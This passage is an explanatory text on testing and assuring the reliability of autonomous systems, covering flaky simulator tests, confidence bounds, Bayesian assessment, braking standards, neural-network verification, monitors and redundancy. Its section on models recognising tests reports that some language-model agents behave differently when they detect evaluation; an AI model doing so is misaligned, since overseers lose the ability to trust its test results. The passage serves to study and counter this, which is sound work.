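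Physics calculations, image rendering and the timing of parallel processes can all vary between runs, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026). The system under test can vary too. When researchers tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, for *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), they could not fully reproduce many of the failures. They mainly blamed Apollo, but the simulator also slowed down as it ran more tests.

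Testers often discard tests with mixed results, as the 2022 study did. This is risky because an intermittent failure of the robot produces the same mixed results as an unreliable simulator. To tell them apart, testers can record everything the robot's software receives in a failed run and play it back several times. If the software's responses differ between replays, at least some of the variation comes from the robot. If they are always the same, the variation probably came from the simulator, although a replay may not reproduce every timing effect.

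Testers can also repeat a failure in a second simulator, which is the idea behind *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025). Suppose a search finds 100 failures, of which 40 are real and 60 come from quirks of the first simulator. If the second simulator reproduces 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others, 38 failures remain, and 32 of them are real. Checking only those 38 saves a lot of work but misses eight real failures, so testers should give the other 62 a lower priority instead of deleting them.

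Two simulators may also leave out the same things. A simulator that models only the car could not have shown Waymo's January failure in Austin, which began with a remote assistant's wrong answer. Testers can find such gaps only by comparing simulated runs with real ones and investigating the differences.

### A test plan for the delivery robot

The plan below looks for people whom the robot fails to stop for, using the ten conditions in the covering array.

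1. Write the requirement, for example that the robot always stops at least one metre from a person, whichever of the ten conditions are present.
2. Stage the 13 encounters that cover every triple of values, using an actor or a dummy on a closed pavement.
3. Run each encounter ten times, which makes 130 runs. Restart the robot and clear its memory before each run, and record all its sensor data.
4. Sort the encounters by their results.

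| Failures in ten runs | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Input-specific failure | Change one condition at a time, with ten runs each, to find which ones matter |
| 1 to 9 | Intermittent failure | Compare the recordings of good and bad runs, and replay them |
| 0 | No failure, or a rare one | Use simulation search and fault injection to look for it |

Ten runs give only a rough classification. A robot that fails 90% of the time in a given encounter has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs, and one that fails 10% of the time has the same chance of passing all ten.

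The order of the failures can also help. If the robot passes seven runs and then fails three, the chance that all three failures would come last in a random order is one in 120. It is more likely that something carried over between runs despite the restart, such as a hot processor or a dirty lens. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes such effects from chance and recommends running each test from exactly the same state.

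5. Run a second series without restarting the robot, because it won't restart between pedestrians in real use. Failures that appear only in this series point to leftover state.
6. Repeat any failure found in simulation on the closed pavement, again ten times.
7. Watch the robot's intended streets for people and situations missing from the list, such as someone who has fallen, and add them to the next round of tests.

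## How much testing does a claim of reliability need?

Even if the delivery robot stops correctly in all 130 runs of the test plan, it could still fail sometimes. A robot that fails on average once in 100 encounters has a 27% chance of passing every run. The result only makes some failure rates implausible. How low a rate the testers can claim depends on how many runs they did, how much the runs differed and how closely they matched real use.

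### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs, its chance of passing n runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the robot's failure rate after 130 clean runs is about 3/130, or 2.3%. It would take about 3,000 clean runs to support the limit that the regulator accepted for the Sizewell B protection system, one failure in 1,000 demands, and 30,000 to support the original requirement of one in 10,000.

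The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It is not the probability that this robot's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

Failures raise the bound but don't make the data useless. It becomes about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

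A good system can also fail a strict test. A robot that fails once in 2,000 encounters has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of one in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 encounters has a 74% chance. Developers who want to pass therefore need a failure rate well below the limit.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

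Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used the same reasoning, in the form

C = 1 − R^n

where R is the chance of completing a mile without a failure, n is the number of miles and C is the confidence. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

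Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for harder questions and more common events.

| What the fleet has to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
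| It is better than human drivers, if its true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes so long because the fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths first. At the distances given for the 20% improvement, the fleet would have an 80% chance of demonstrating that improvement.

Fleets have grown since 2016. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in the autumn of 2025, 275 million miles would take less than three years, but 11 billion would still take more than a century. The largest figures are for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths, 580 million miles of driving would have about an 87% chance of showing that they were safer.

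Miles driven are a poor measure of how much a specific response, such as stopping for a school bus, has been tested, because most miles include no school bus. Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 3,000 a week, one week without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, if somebody checked every encounter. It is much easier to show that a car reliably stops for school buses than that it rarely kills anyone, because cars encounter school buses often and the acceptable failure rate is higher.

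### Failures that must almost never happen

Some systems have to meet far stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software at that limit would fail about once every ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

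Even if reliability keeps improving as developers remove bugs, reaching the target can take impractically long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

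The argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that handles a single input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that handles an input a month needs 16 days. A fast simulator might make it easier to test an emergency function that a robot rarely needs, but testers also have to check each answer, and Butler and Finelli point out that slower systems usually take longer to process each input.

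Littlewood likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". A developer who claims one failure in a billion hours must be relying on something besides test results.

### Using what testers already know

Bayesian methods, unlike the rule of three, use what the testers knew before the first run. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But a test with few or no failures changes the prior only a little, so the conclusion depends heavily on a distribution that nobody can fully justify.

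*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. A statement such as "I am 90% confident that these cars cause at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers" is enough. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

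For a fleet with no deaths, the most pessimistic prior assumes that good cars only just meet the target rate ε and that bad cars are only just worse than the permitted rate p. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence, the confidence after n miles is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are good starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95%. Multiplying the odds by the required 2.1 takes 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is only 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and needs to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million. The RAND figure of 275 million lies between the two.

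The reduction in test miles comes entirely from the prior evidence. Somebody who was already 95% confident would need no test miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simulations, from the record of similar systems, or from a separate safety system simple enough for engineers to verify. A company that wants to drive 69 million miles instead of 275 million has to defend its initial 90% confidence as carefully as its test results. Under this method, clean driving also can't support a claim that the cars are better than the target rate, because the prior gives no reason to believe they are.

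After a death in testing, an assessor who began with strong confidence in the cars can need more test miles than one who didn't. To support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the rate was at most a hundredth of the human rate needs 3.9 billion miles. An assessor who treated all failure rates as equally likely beforehand needs only about 1.15 billion. This is because "at most a hundredth of the human rate" includes cars that almost never kill anyone. In the worst case, the first assessor's confidence was in cars that safe, and even one death is strong evidence that the tested cars are not.

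### Why repeats are no substitute for variety

The rule of three applies only to independent runs. If the robot has stopped nine times for the same woman with the same pushchair, the testers learn much less from a tenth run with her than from a run with somebody new.

A standard correction, which survey researchers use when they interview several people from one household, estimates how much repeats are worth. If testers do n runs in total, with m runs of each scenario, these count as roughly

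n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs. Here r is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if one outcome gives no clue to the other and 1 if they always agree. The table applies the formula to 100 scenarios, each run ten times without a failure.

| Correlation r | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
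| 0.1 | 526 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

A correlation of 0.5 could arise if the robot is perfect in most scenarios and fails half the time in the rest. Ten runs of a flawed scenario would almost certainly include a failure, so a clean record means that at most about 3% of scenarios are flawed. The robot fails half the time in those, so its overall failure rate is at most about 1.5%, close to the formula's bound of 1.6%. Other patterns with the same correlation can give a bound as low as 0.5%, so the formula is on the cautious side here.

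Extra repeats soon add little. With r = 0.5, 100 scenarios count as at most 200 independent runs, however often the testers repeat them. A thousand different scenarios, run once each, would support a bound of 0.3% whatever r is.

Testers can't estimate r from a record with no failures. If all 1,000 runs succeed, the outcomes could agree because the runs are correlated or because the robot is very good. Testers have to estimate r from other data, such as results from an earlier version that did fail. GPT-5.2's results on τ-bench imply a correlation of roughly 0.7, at which 1,000 runs would count as about 140 independent runs. But that agent failed about 40% of the time, and the correlation may be quite different for a system that rarely fails. The safest choice is to assume r = 1 and count scenarios rather than runs.

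### A record that is too clean

Runs of different scenarios can depend on each other too. Inputs that cause failures often occur close together, as when a robot enters a foggy street, and one failure can corrupt a system's memory and lead to more. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this with two numbers, the overall failure rate x and the chance λ that one failure follows another. The probability of n successes in a row is then

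(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n−1)

A robot that fails in one run out of ten has about a 0.003% chance of passing 100 runs in a row if its failures are independent. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the overall failure rate stays the same, the failures come in long bursts with long gaps between them, and the chance rises to about 30%. If every run has the same outcome as the first, the chance is 90%, the same as for a single run, so the other 99 runs provide no more evidence of reliability.

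Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that an assessor who allows for some positive correlation between runs may at first become more confident as runs without failures accumulate, and then less confident. A very long record without failures may mean that the system is good, but it may also mean that the tests are too easy or that the checking program misses failures. In some cases, an assessor can justifiably be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none.

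Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the system could plausibly contain no faults, as a simple reactor protection system might, but it still reaches a ceiling. An assessor who is 70% confident that there are no faults, and gives a 10% probability to positive correlation, can never justify more than 87.5% confidence from clean runs alone.

These worst-case results aren't a reason to stop testing. Testers can rule out some of the pessimistic explanations. For example, they can disable the robot's camera in a few runs to confirm that the checking program reports the resulting collisions. This is more useful than another thousand clean runs with an untested checking program.

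### Whose encounters the figure describes

A failure rate depends on the mix of situations, so Salako and Zhao require test cases to follow the operational profile, meaning that they occur with the same probabilities as in real use. The 130 runs in the robot's test plan don't meet this requirement, because the testers chose the encounters to cover combinations of conditions. The 2.3% bound from those runs therefore doesn't apply to the robot's failure rate on any real street.

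Even a properly sampled test can provide little evidence about rare situations. Suppose testers record 3,000 encounters without a failure on a street where 1% of people carry large boxes. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.1%, but only 30 of the encounters involved a box, so the bound for people with boxes is about 10%. On a street beside a parcel depot, where 30% of pedestrians carry boxes, the overall bound would be about 3%.

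Testers can prepare for such streets by testing the rare group more often than it occurs. If the system had no failures in 300 encounters with people carrying boxes and 2,700 with other people, the upper bounds on its failure rates would be 1% and about 0.1%, respectively. Testers can then weight the two bounds by the mix of people on any street, which gives a bound of 1% even if everyone there carries a box.

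The records also have to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a safety monitor that either accepts a car's planned movement or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses two hazards, an error rate below 0.01%. But if only 100 of the decisions involved a hazard, the monitor missed 2% of the hazards, and the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 6%. Salako and Muhammad find that logs that don't separate the two kinds of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

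Large numbers of decisions can also be misleading. A monitor that decides ten times a second makes 50,000 decisions in 83 minutes, and most of them concern almost the same scene as the previous decision. Needless interventions are hard to count because, if the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the log doesn't show what would have happened without braking. Analysts have to reconstruct that with a model.

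### What an update does to the evidence

Developers change their software while they collect evidence about it, so Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence about an old version still applies to the new one. For example, a company might release version B after version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for the 90% assessor to be 95% confident that version A is at least as safe as a human driver.

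| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B needs without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the assessor asks for more miles than version A needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had 90% confidence that version A met a very strict target, but has only the weaker belief that version B is probably no worse than A. If engineers can justify the stricter belief about B directly, they should use it.

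The same calculation applies to unchanged software in a new city, where the doubt is about the roads.

A doubt of 1% isn't excessive. Waymo presumably expected its August 2025 release to be an improvement, but it made the cars drive past stopped school buses. Frequent updates make the problem worse because each version is driven fewer miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and changes its software every four weeks collects eight million miles per version. If no events occur in those miles, they support an upper bound of about 38 events per 100 million miles. That is below the human rate of 77 for reported injuries, but 34 times the human rate for deaths.

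Developers can limit the harm from a bad release by giving it to a few vehicles first and adding more as those vehicles accumulate miles without a failure. Salako and Muhammad cite a method that ties each stage of the rollout to a conservative prediction of how long the vehicles will operate without a failure.

### What an automatic-braking test can establish

Official tests for ordinary cars have a narrower aim than estimating a failure rate. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) concerns FMVSS 127, which requires all new light vehicles to brake automatically for other vehicles and pedestrians. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically when a collision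 is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

A track test of one scenario can't show that a car responds correctly every time. After ten runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in that scenario is still 26%. A rule that allows a failure also makes it easier for less consistent cars to pass. The table compares three passing rules.

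| Chance of braking correctly on each run | Passes a single run | Passes two runs out of three | Passes five runs out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99.97% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 59% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 17% |

Allowing one failure in three is reasonable if the test equipment sometimes causes failures, but it also makes the test easier to pass for a car that itself fails one time in ten.

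False alarms need a separate and much longer test. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes complaints from truck drivers that their vehicles braked for the shadow of an overpass or for guardrails on a curve. In one investigation, NHTSA had 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a travel lane. A driver who goes under 20 overpasses a day goes under 7,300 a year. To show that shadows cause fewer than one false alarm a year for that driver, testers would need about 22,000 passes without a false alarm, which is practical only with recordings from ordinary driving.

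The American standard may take effect later than planned. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. An industry group also challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

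The two-year extension is still a proposal, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* treats it as decided. The proposal would also give small manufacturers until September 2032, clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a check that the system detects its own malfunctions and warns the driver.

### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations are valid only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. This may not be true of agents built on language models. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported that some models can often distinguish tests from real use, and that some behave differently when they identify a situation as a test. Sometimes a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Counting these remarks probably underestimates how often models respond to signs of a test, since a model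 could do so without writing about them.

Suppose an agent passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests and follows the rules more carefully when it does. Only the other 300 runs show how it behaves with customers, so the bound on its failure rate in use is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the clean record provides almost no evidence about that rate.

More tests of the same kind don't help, because they all share the feature that the agent recognises. They resemble the perfectly correlated runs that Salako and Zhao describe, in which a hundred successes provide no more evidence than one. Varying the scenarios doesn't help either if every scenario still looks like a test.

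A test can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that classifies a payment system as simulated may take risks that it would avoid with real money.

Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests, including the ordinary clutter of a customer's account. They can then mix the tests with real requests, for which a person approves the agent's actions before they take effect, and check whether the agent handles the two differently. Even if they find no difference in handling, the agent may have noticed a sign of testing that they missed. The most direct evidence comes from checking a random sample of the agent's work in actual use. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases contain no failures, the 0.1% bound applies to actual use, at least until the agent is updated or customers' requests change.

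## Can consistent behaviour be proved or built in?

Testing checks one input at a time, so it can't rule out a failure on an input that nobody tried. Engineers can sometimes prove that a component gives the required response to every input in a stated range. When they can't, they can still design the rest of the system to limit the harm from a failure, or train the model to respond more consistently.

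### Proving a property over a range of inputs

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a property, such as "for every input in this region, the score is above zero". A program called a verifier calculates upper and lower limits on the score across the whole region. If the lower limit is above zero, the property is proved. If the limits are too loose to prove it, the verifier splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part. It also searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property.

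Suppose a robot brakes when a tiny network gives a score above zero. The network has two inputs, a camera reading x and a laser reading y. When a person is ahead, x is between 1 and 3 and y is between 1 and 2. The hidden layer has two units, a and b:

a = max(0, x + y)

b = max(0, x − y)

score = a − b − 0.5

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the smallest and largest possible value at each step. The sum x + y lies between 2 and 5. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 2, so b lies between 0 and 2. The lower bound on the score uses the smallest a and the largest b, which gives 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5. This bound doesn't prove that the robot always brakes.

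No input gives −0.5, because unit a is smallest when x is 1 and unit b is largest when x is 3. Splitting the range of x in half reduces the error.

| Range of x | Unit a | Unit b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 to 5 | 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 4.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 4.5 |

The score is above zero in both halves, so the network tells the robot to brake for every pair of readings in the region.

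Better verifiers also track how the units depend on the inputs. When x is between 2 and 3, it is never smaller than y, so b is x − y. The score is then (x + y) − (x − y) − 0.5 = 2y − 0.5, which is at least 1.5. Linear bound propagation extends this to units that may or may not be zero by enclosing each one between two straight lines.

Splitting soon takes a lot of computation. Halving the range of every pixel in a 10,000-pixel picture would give 2^10,000 parts. Verifiers therefore often split on hidden units, treating "x − y is positive" and "x − y is negative" as separate cases. A network with 300 hidden units still has up to 2^300 cases, although a verifier can usually eliminate most of them without checking each one.

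### From aircraft avoidance to larger networks

The ACAS Xu system tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out wrong advice on inputs between the simulated ones.

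*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. It proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It also found a fault in one network, whose advice for a particular input disagreed with the original table.

A verifier can also correctly find violations of a property that doesn't describe what people want. One property required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The verifier found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reported a result, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

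Verifiers have become much faster since then. Katz and colleagues needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove one property on 41 networks, and ran out of time on four more. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of the gain comes from better hardware, since these tools ran on machines with graphics chips.

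The table shows how the best tool did on ACAS Xu and four other sets of problems from the competition.

| Networks | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety checks for small controllers | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Photo classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

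A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some problems for the large photo classifier let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary. The controller problems cover every state within set limits, but each state consists of only two to six numbers.

The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for self-driving cars. One of the three networks recognised 96% of German test signs, yet no tool proved any property, and the best tool found a harmful change in 36 of 45 problems (80%). The 45 problems came from only nine pictures, each tested with five limits on the size of the change, so the 80% is not an estimate of how often signs in general are vulnerable.

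Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make them less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of small test photos correctly, and verification showed that 66% would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps classified 57% correctly, and 35% were proved to stay correct under changes of that size. A robot that needed the wider guarantee would classify ordinary pictures much less accurately.

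Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, although one early-stage tool accounted for 955 of the 1,135 cases. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, made one error, on a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples. On small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be right, but the set's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have received the same score.

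Rounding can also make a running system behave differently from what was proved. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the robot's chip rounds its results, so a score barely above zero in the proof could fall below zero in use. Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring the score to be above zero by a margin.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works for networks of any size. The software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the detector on each copy and uses the most common answer. This answer can't change suddenly, because a small change to the picture barely changes the collection of noisy copies.

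Let p be the probability that the detector reports a person on a noisy copy, and σ the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel. Suppose someone alters the original picture by a distance R, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The probability of reporting a person is then still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. The result stays above one half, so the most common answer stays the same, as long as R is smaller than the certified radius:

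certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Testers have to estimate p from a sample. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and the detector reports a person on all 1,000 noisy copies. By the rule of three, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69.

This doesn't cover the adversarial change described earlier, which shifted each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, a distance of 1. If the detector gave the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, the radius would be about 1.0, just enough to cover that change, but this would take a hundred times as much computation. More noise would also increase the radius, but only if the detector still recognised people in the noisier pictures.

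The guarantee is probabilistic because, with these settings, a picture that shouldn't get a certificate has up to a 5% chance of getting one. The guarantee also covers only the most common answer, not the original detector's answer to a single picture. A robot that takes ten pictures a second would have to run its network 10,000 times a second to use 1,000 copies of each.

### What a proof leaves out

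An answer can be provably constant and still be wrong. If a detector misses everybody behind a large box, it may report "nobody there" for a picture of a person behind one and for every slightly altered version of that picture. That dangerous mistake would then have a large certified radius. Researchers who measure certified accuracy therefore count only pictures for which the answer is also correct, so somebody has to supply the correct answers.

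Engineers can easily specify "every picture within 2 steps of this one", but nobody knows how to write "every picture that contains a person" as limits on pixels. Some competition problems avoid this difficulty by using a generator, a second network that produces pictures from a few settings. In one set of problems, the settings include an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The proof can then cover a range of positions, but only for pictures the generator can produce.

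Also, a proof about one network does not cover the rest of the system. A proof about the bus detector in Waymo's cars would not have stopped the cars from moving under the faulty rule, or corrected the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin.

### Monitors and fallback states

Simple components are easier to verify, so engineers often pair a complex controller with a simple monitor that can override it. In a delivery robot, a network could choose the route while a separate laser scanner and a few lines of code cut the motor whenever something is too close. The network can then make mistakes without causing a collision, provided the monitor stops the robot in time.

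If a person is standing still, the monitor has to start braking at a distance of at least

v × t + v² / (2a) + required gap

where v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. Suppose the delay is 0.2 seconds, the deceleration is 1.5 metres per second squared and the required gap is one metre. At 1.5 metres per second, the monitor has to act at 2.05 metres, but at 0.5 metres per second, 1.18 metres is enough.

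On a crowded pavement, somebody is nearly always within two metres, so the faster robot would hardly move. Designers could make it slow down near people. They could also have the monitor ignore anything outside the robot's path, but the monitor would then need to predict where people will walk, which would make it harder to verify.

A monitor helps most when it doesn't share the controller's weaknesses. If the controller fails in one encounter in 100 and the monitor independently misses one failure in 100, both fail in one encounter in 10,000. If both rely on the same camera, low sun can make both fail at once. The monitor also has to be switched on. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off in the Uber car that crashed in Tempe.

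Software agents can have monitors too. A few lines of ordinary code could block any refund larger than the price the customer paid, however the agent interprets the request. But that rule can't make the agent pay a refund the customer is owed. Monitors are better at preventing forbidden actions than at ensuring required ones. Braking is an easier case because the required action is also the safe default.

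When a monitor intervenes, it needs a safe fallback state. A delivery robot can usually stand still, but not on a tram line. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Designers therefore need to choose fallback states for different places and test the transition into each one, because a system enters them when something else has gone wrong.

### Abstention and handover to a person

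A system can also abstain, which means it declines to act and asks a person to take over. This works only if it can tell when it is likely to fail. Suppose an agent would get 100 of 1,000 requests wrong and hands over the 200 it is least confident about. Its error rate on the other 800 falls below 10% only if those 200 include more than 20 of the requests it would get wrong.

| How well confidence identifies failures | Failures among the 200 handed over | Failure rate on the other 800 |
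|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 | 10% |
| Partly | 50 | 6.3% |
| Perfectly | 100 | 0% |

Without useful confidence ratings, handing a fifth of the work to people would make the agent no more reliable on the rest. The ratings from agents in the Princeton study were far from perfect, and some were little better than guesses. Abstention is especially weak when the system fails on particular inputs but is confident that it is right.

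The person also has to be available and ready. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, explains that safety assurance in aviation currently relies on automation handing authority back to a human, such as a pilot. That becomes a problem when the automation is meant to reduce the crew, because it then has to deal with some of the emergencies it used to hand over.

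If a driver needs ten seconds to understand the situation, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres before the driver can respond properly. A system can wait for a person to handle a refund, but it usually can't wait in an emergency, when it should enter its fallback state before calling for help.

### Redundant channels and majority voting

Redundancy means giving the same job to several channels, for example three detectors that each decide whether a person is ahead. With majority voting, the robot follows the answer that at least two of them give. If each channel is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

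p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three answers are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. With p = 0.9, the sum is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so voting would cut the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Taking a majority vote among three copies of the same detector doesn't improve accuracy if they all make the same mistakes. If each copy always misses the tenth of pedestrians who carry large boxes, the majority misses them too and is right 90% of the time. Voting can even reduce accuracy on difficult inputs. If three independent channels are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

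Separately developed channels usually fall between these extremes, because some inputs are harder for everybody. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model in which two separately written programs fail together with probability

(average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate between inputs

Suppose each program fails in 5% of ordinary encounters, which make up 90% of the total, and in 55% of difficult ones. Each program then fails 10% of the time on average, but two programs fail together 3.25% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. A majority vote of three programs is right 93.6% of the time, compared with 97.2% under independence, so the difficult encounters halve the improvement over a single program.

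### How independent are separate versions?

Experiments with ordinary software support this model. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written from the same specification. In a million test cases, versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

The verification competition offers a more recent example. CORA, Bright, NNV and ACT, tools from four different universities, failed to settle 2, 7, 9 and 8 of 186 ACAS Xu problems respectively. All four failed on the same problem, which would have had a chance of only about 1 in 6,400 if their failures had been independent. That figure makes the overlap look less likely than it was, because the tools and the problem were chosen after the results were known. A tool that runs out of time is also less dangerous than one that gives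 a wrong answer. Still, the example shows that tools built by separate teams can struggle with the same input.

There is less direct evidence about AI models in this setting. Irrelevant text lowered the accuracy of nearly all the models in Akimitsu's experiment, so most of them shared a weakness. But this doesn't show that they failed on the same questions or gave the same wrong answers, which is what matters for voting.

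Before assuming 97.2%, developers should run all three channels on the same inputs and count how often at least two are wrong together. Different sensors, such as a camera and a laser scanner, are more likely to fail separately than three networks trained on the same pictures, although heavy rain may affect both.

### Training a model to answer alike

*Position* (2026) argues for training language models directly on consistency, because current models often change their answer when only the phrasing, the prompt length or the user's apparent background changes. Rewording may matter less for open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers from 42 models to 30 such questions and their paraphrases. Average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings. But answers with similar text can still differ in important ways,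 as "we will refund €40" and "we won't refund €40" do.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as any method that makes a model's outputs more alike across related inputs or repeated samples, without labelled correct answers. In simple terms, training reduces

average difference between the answers to two versions of an input

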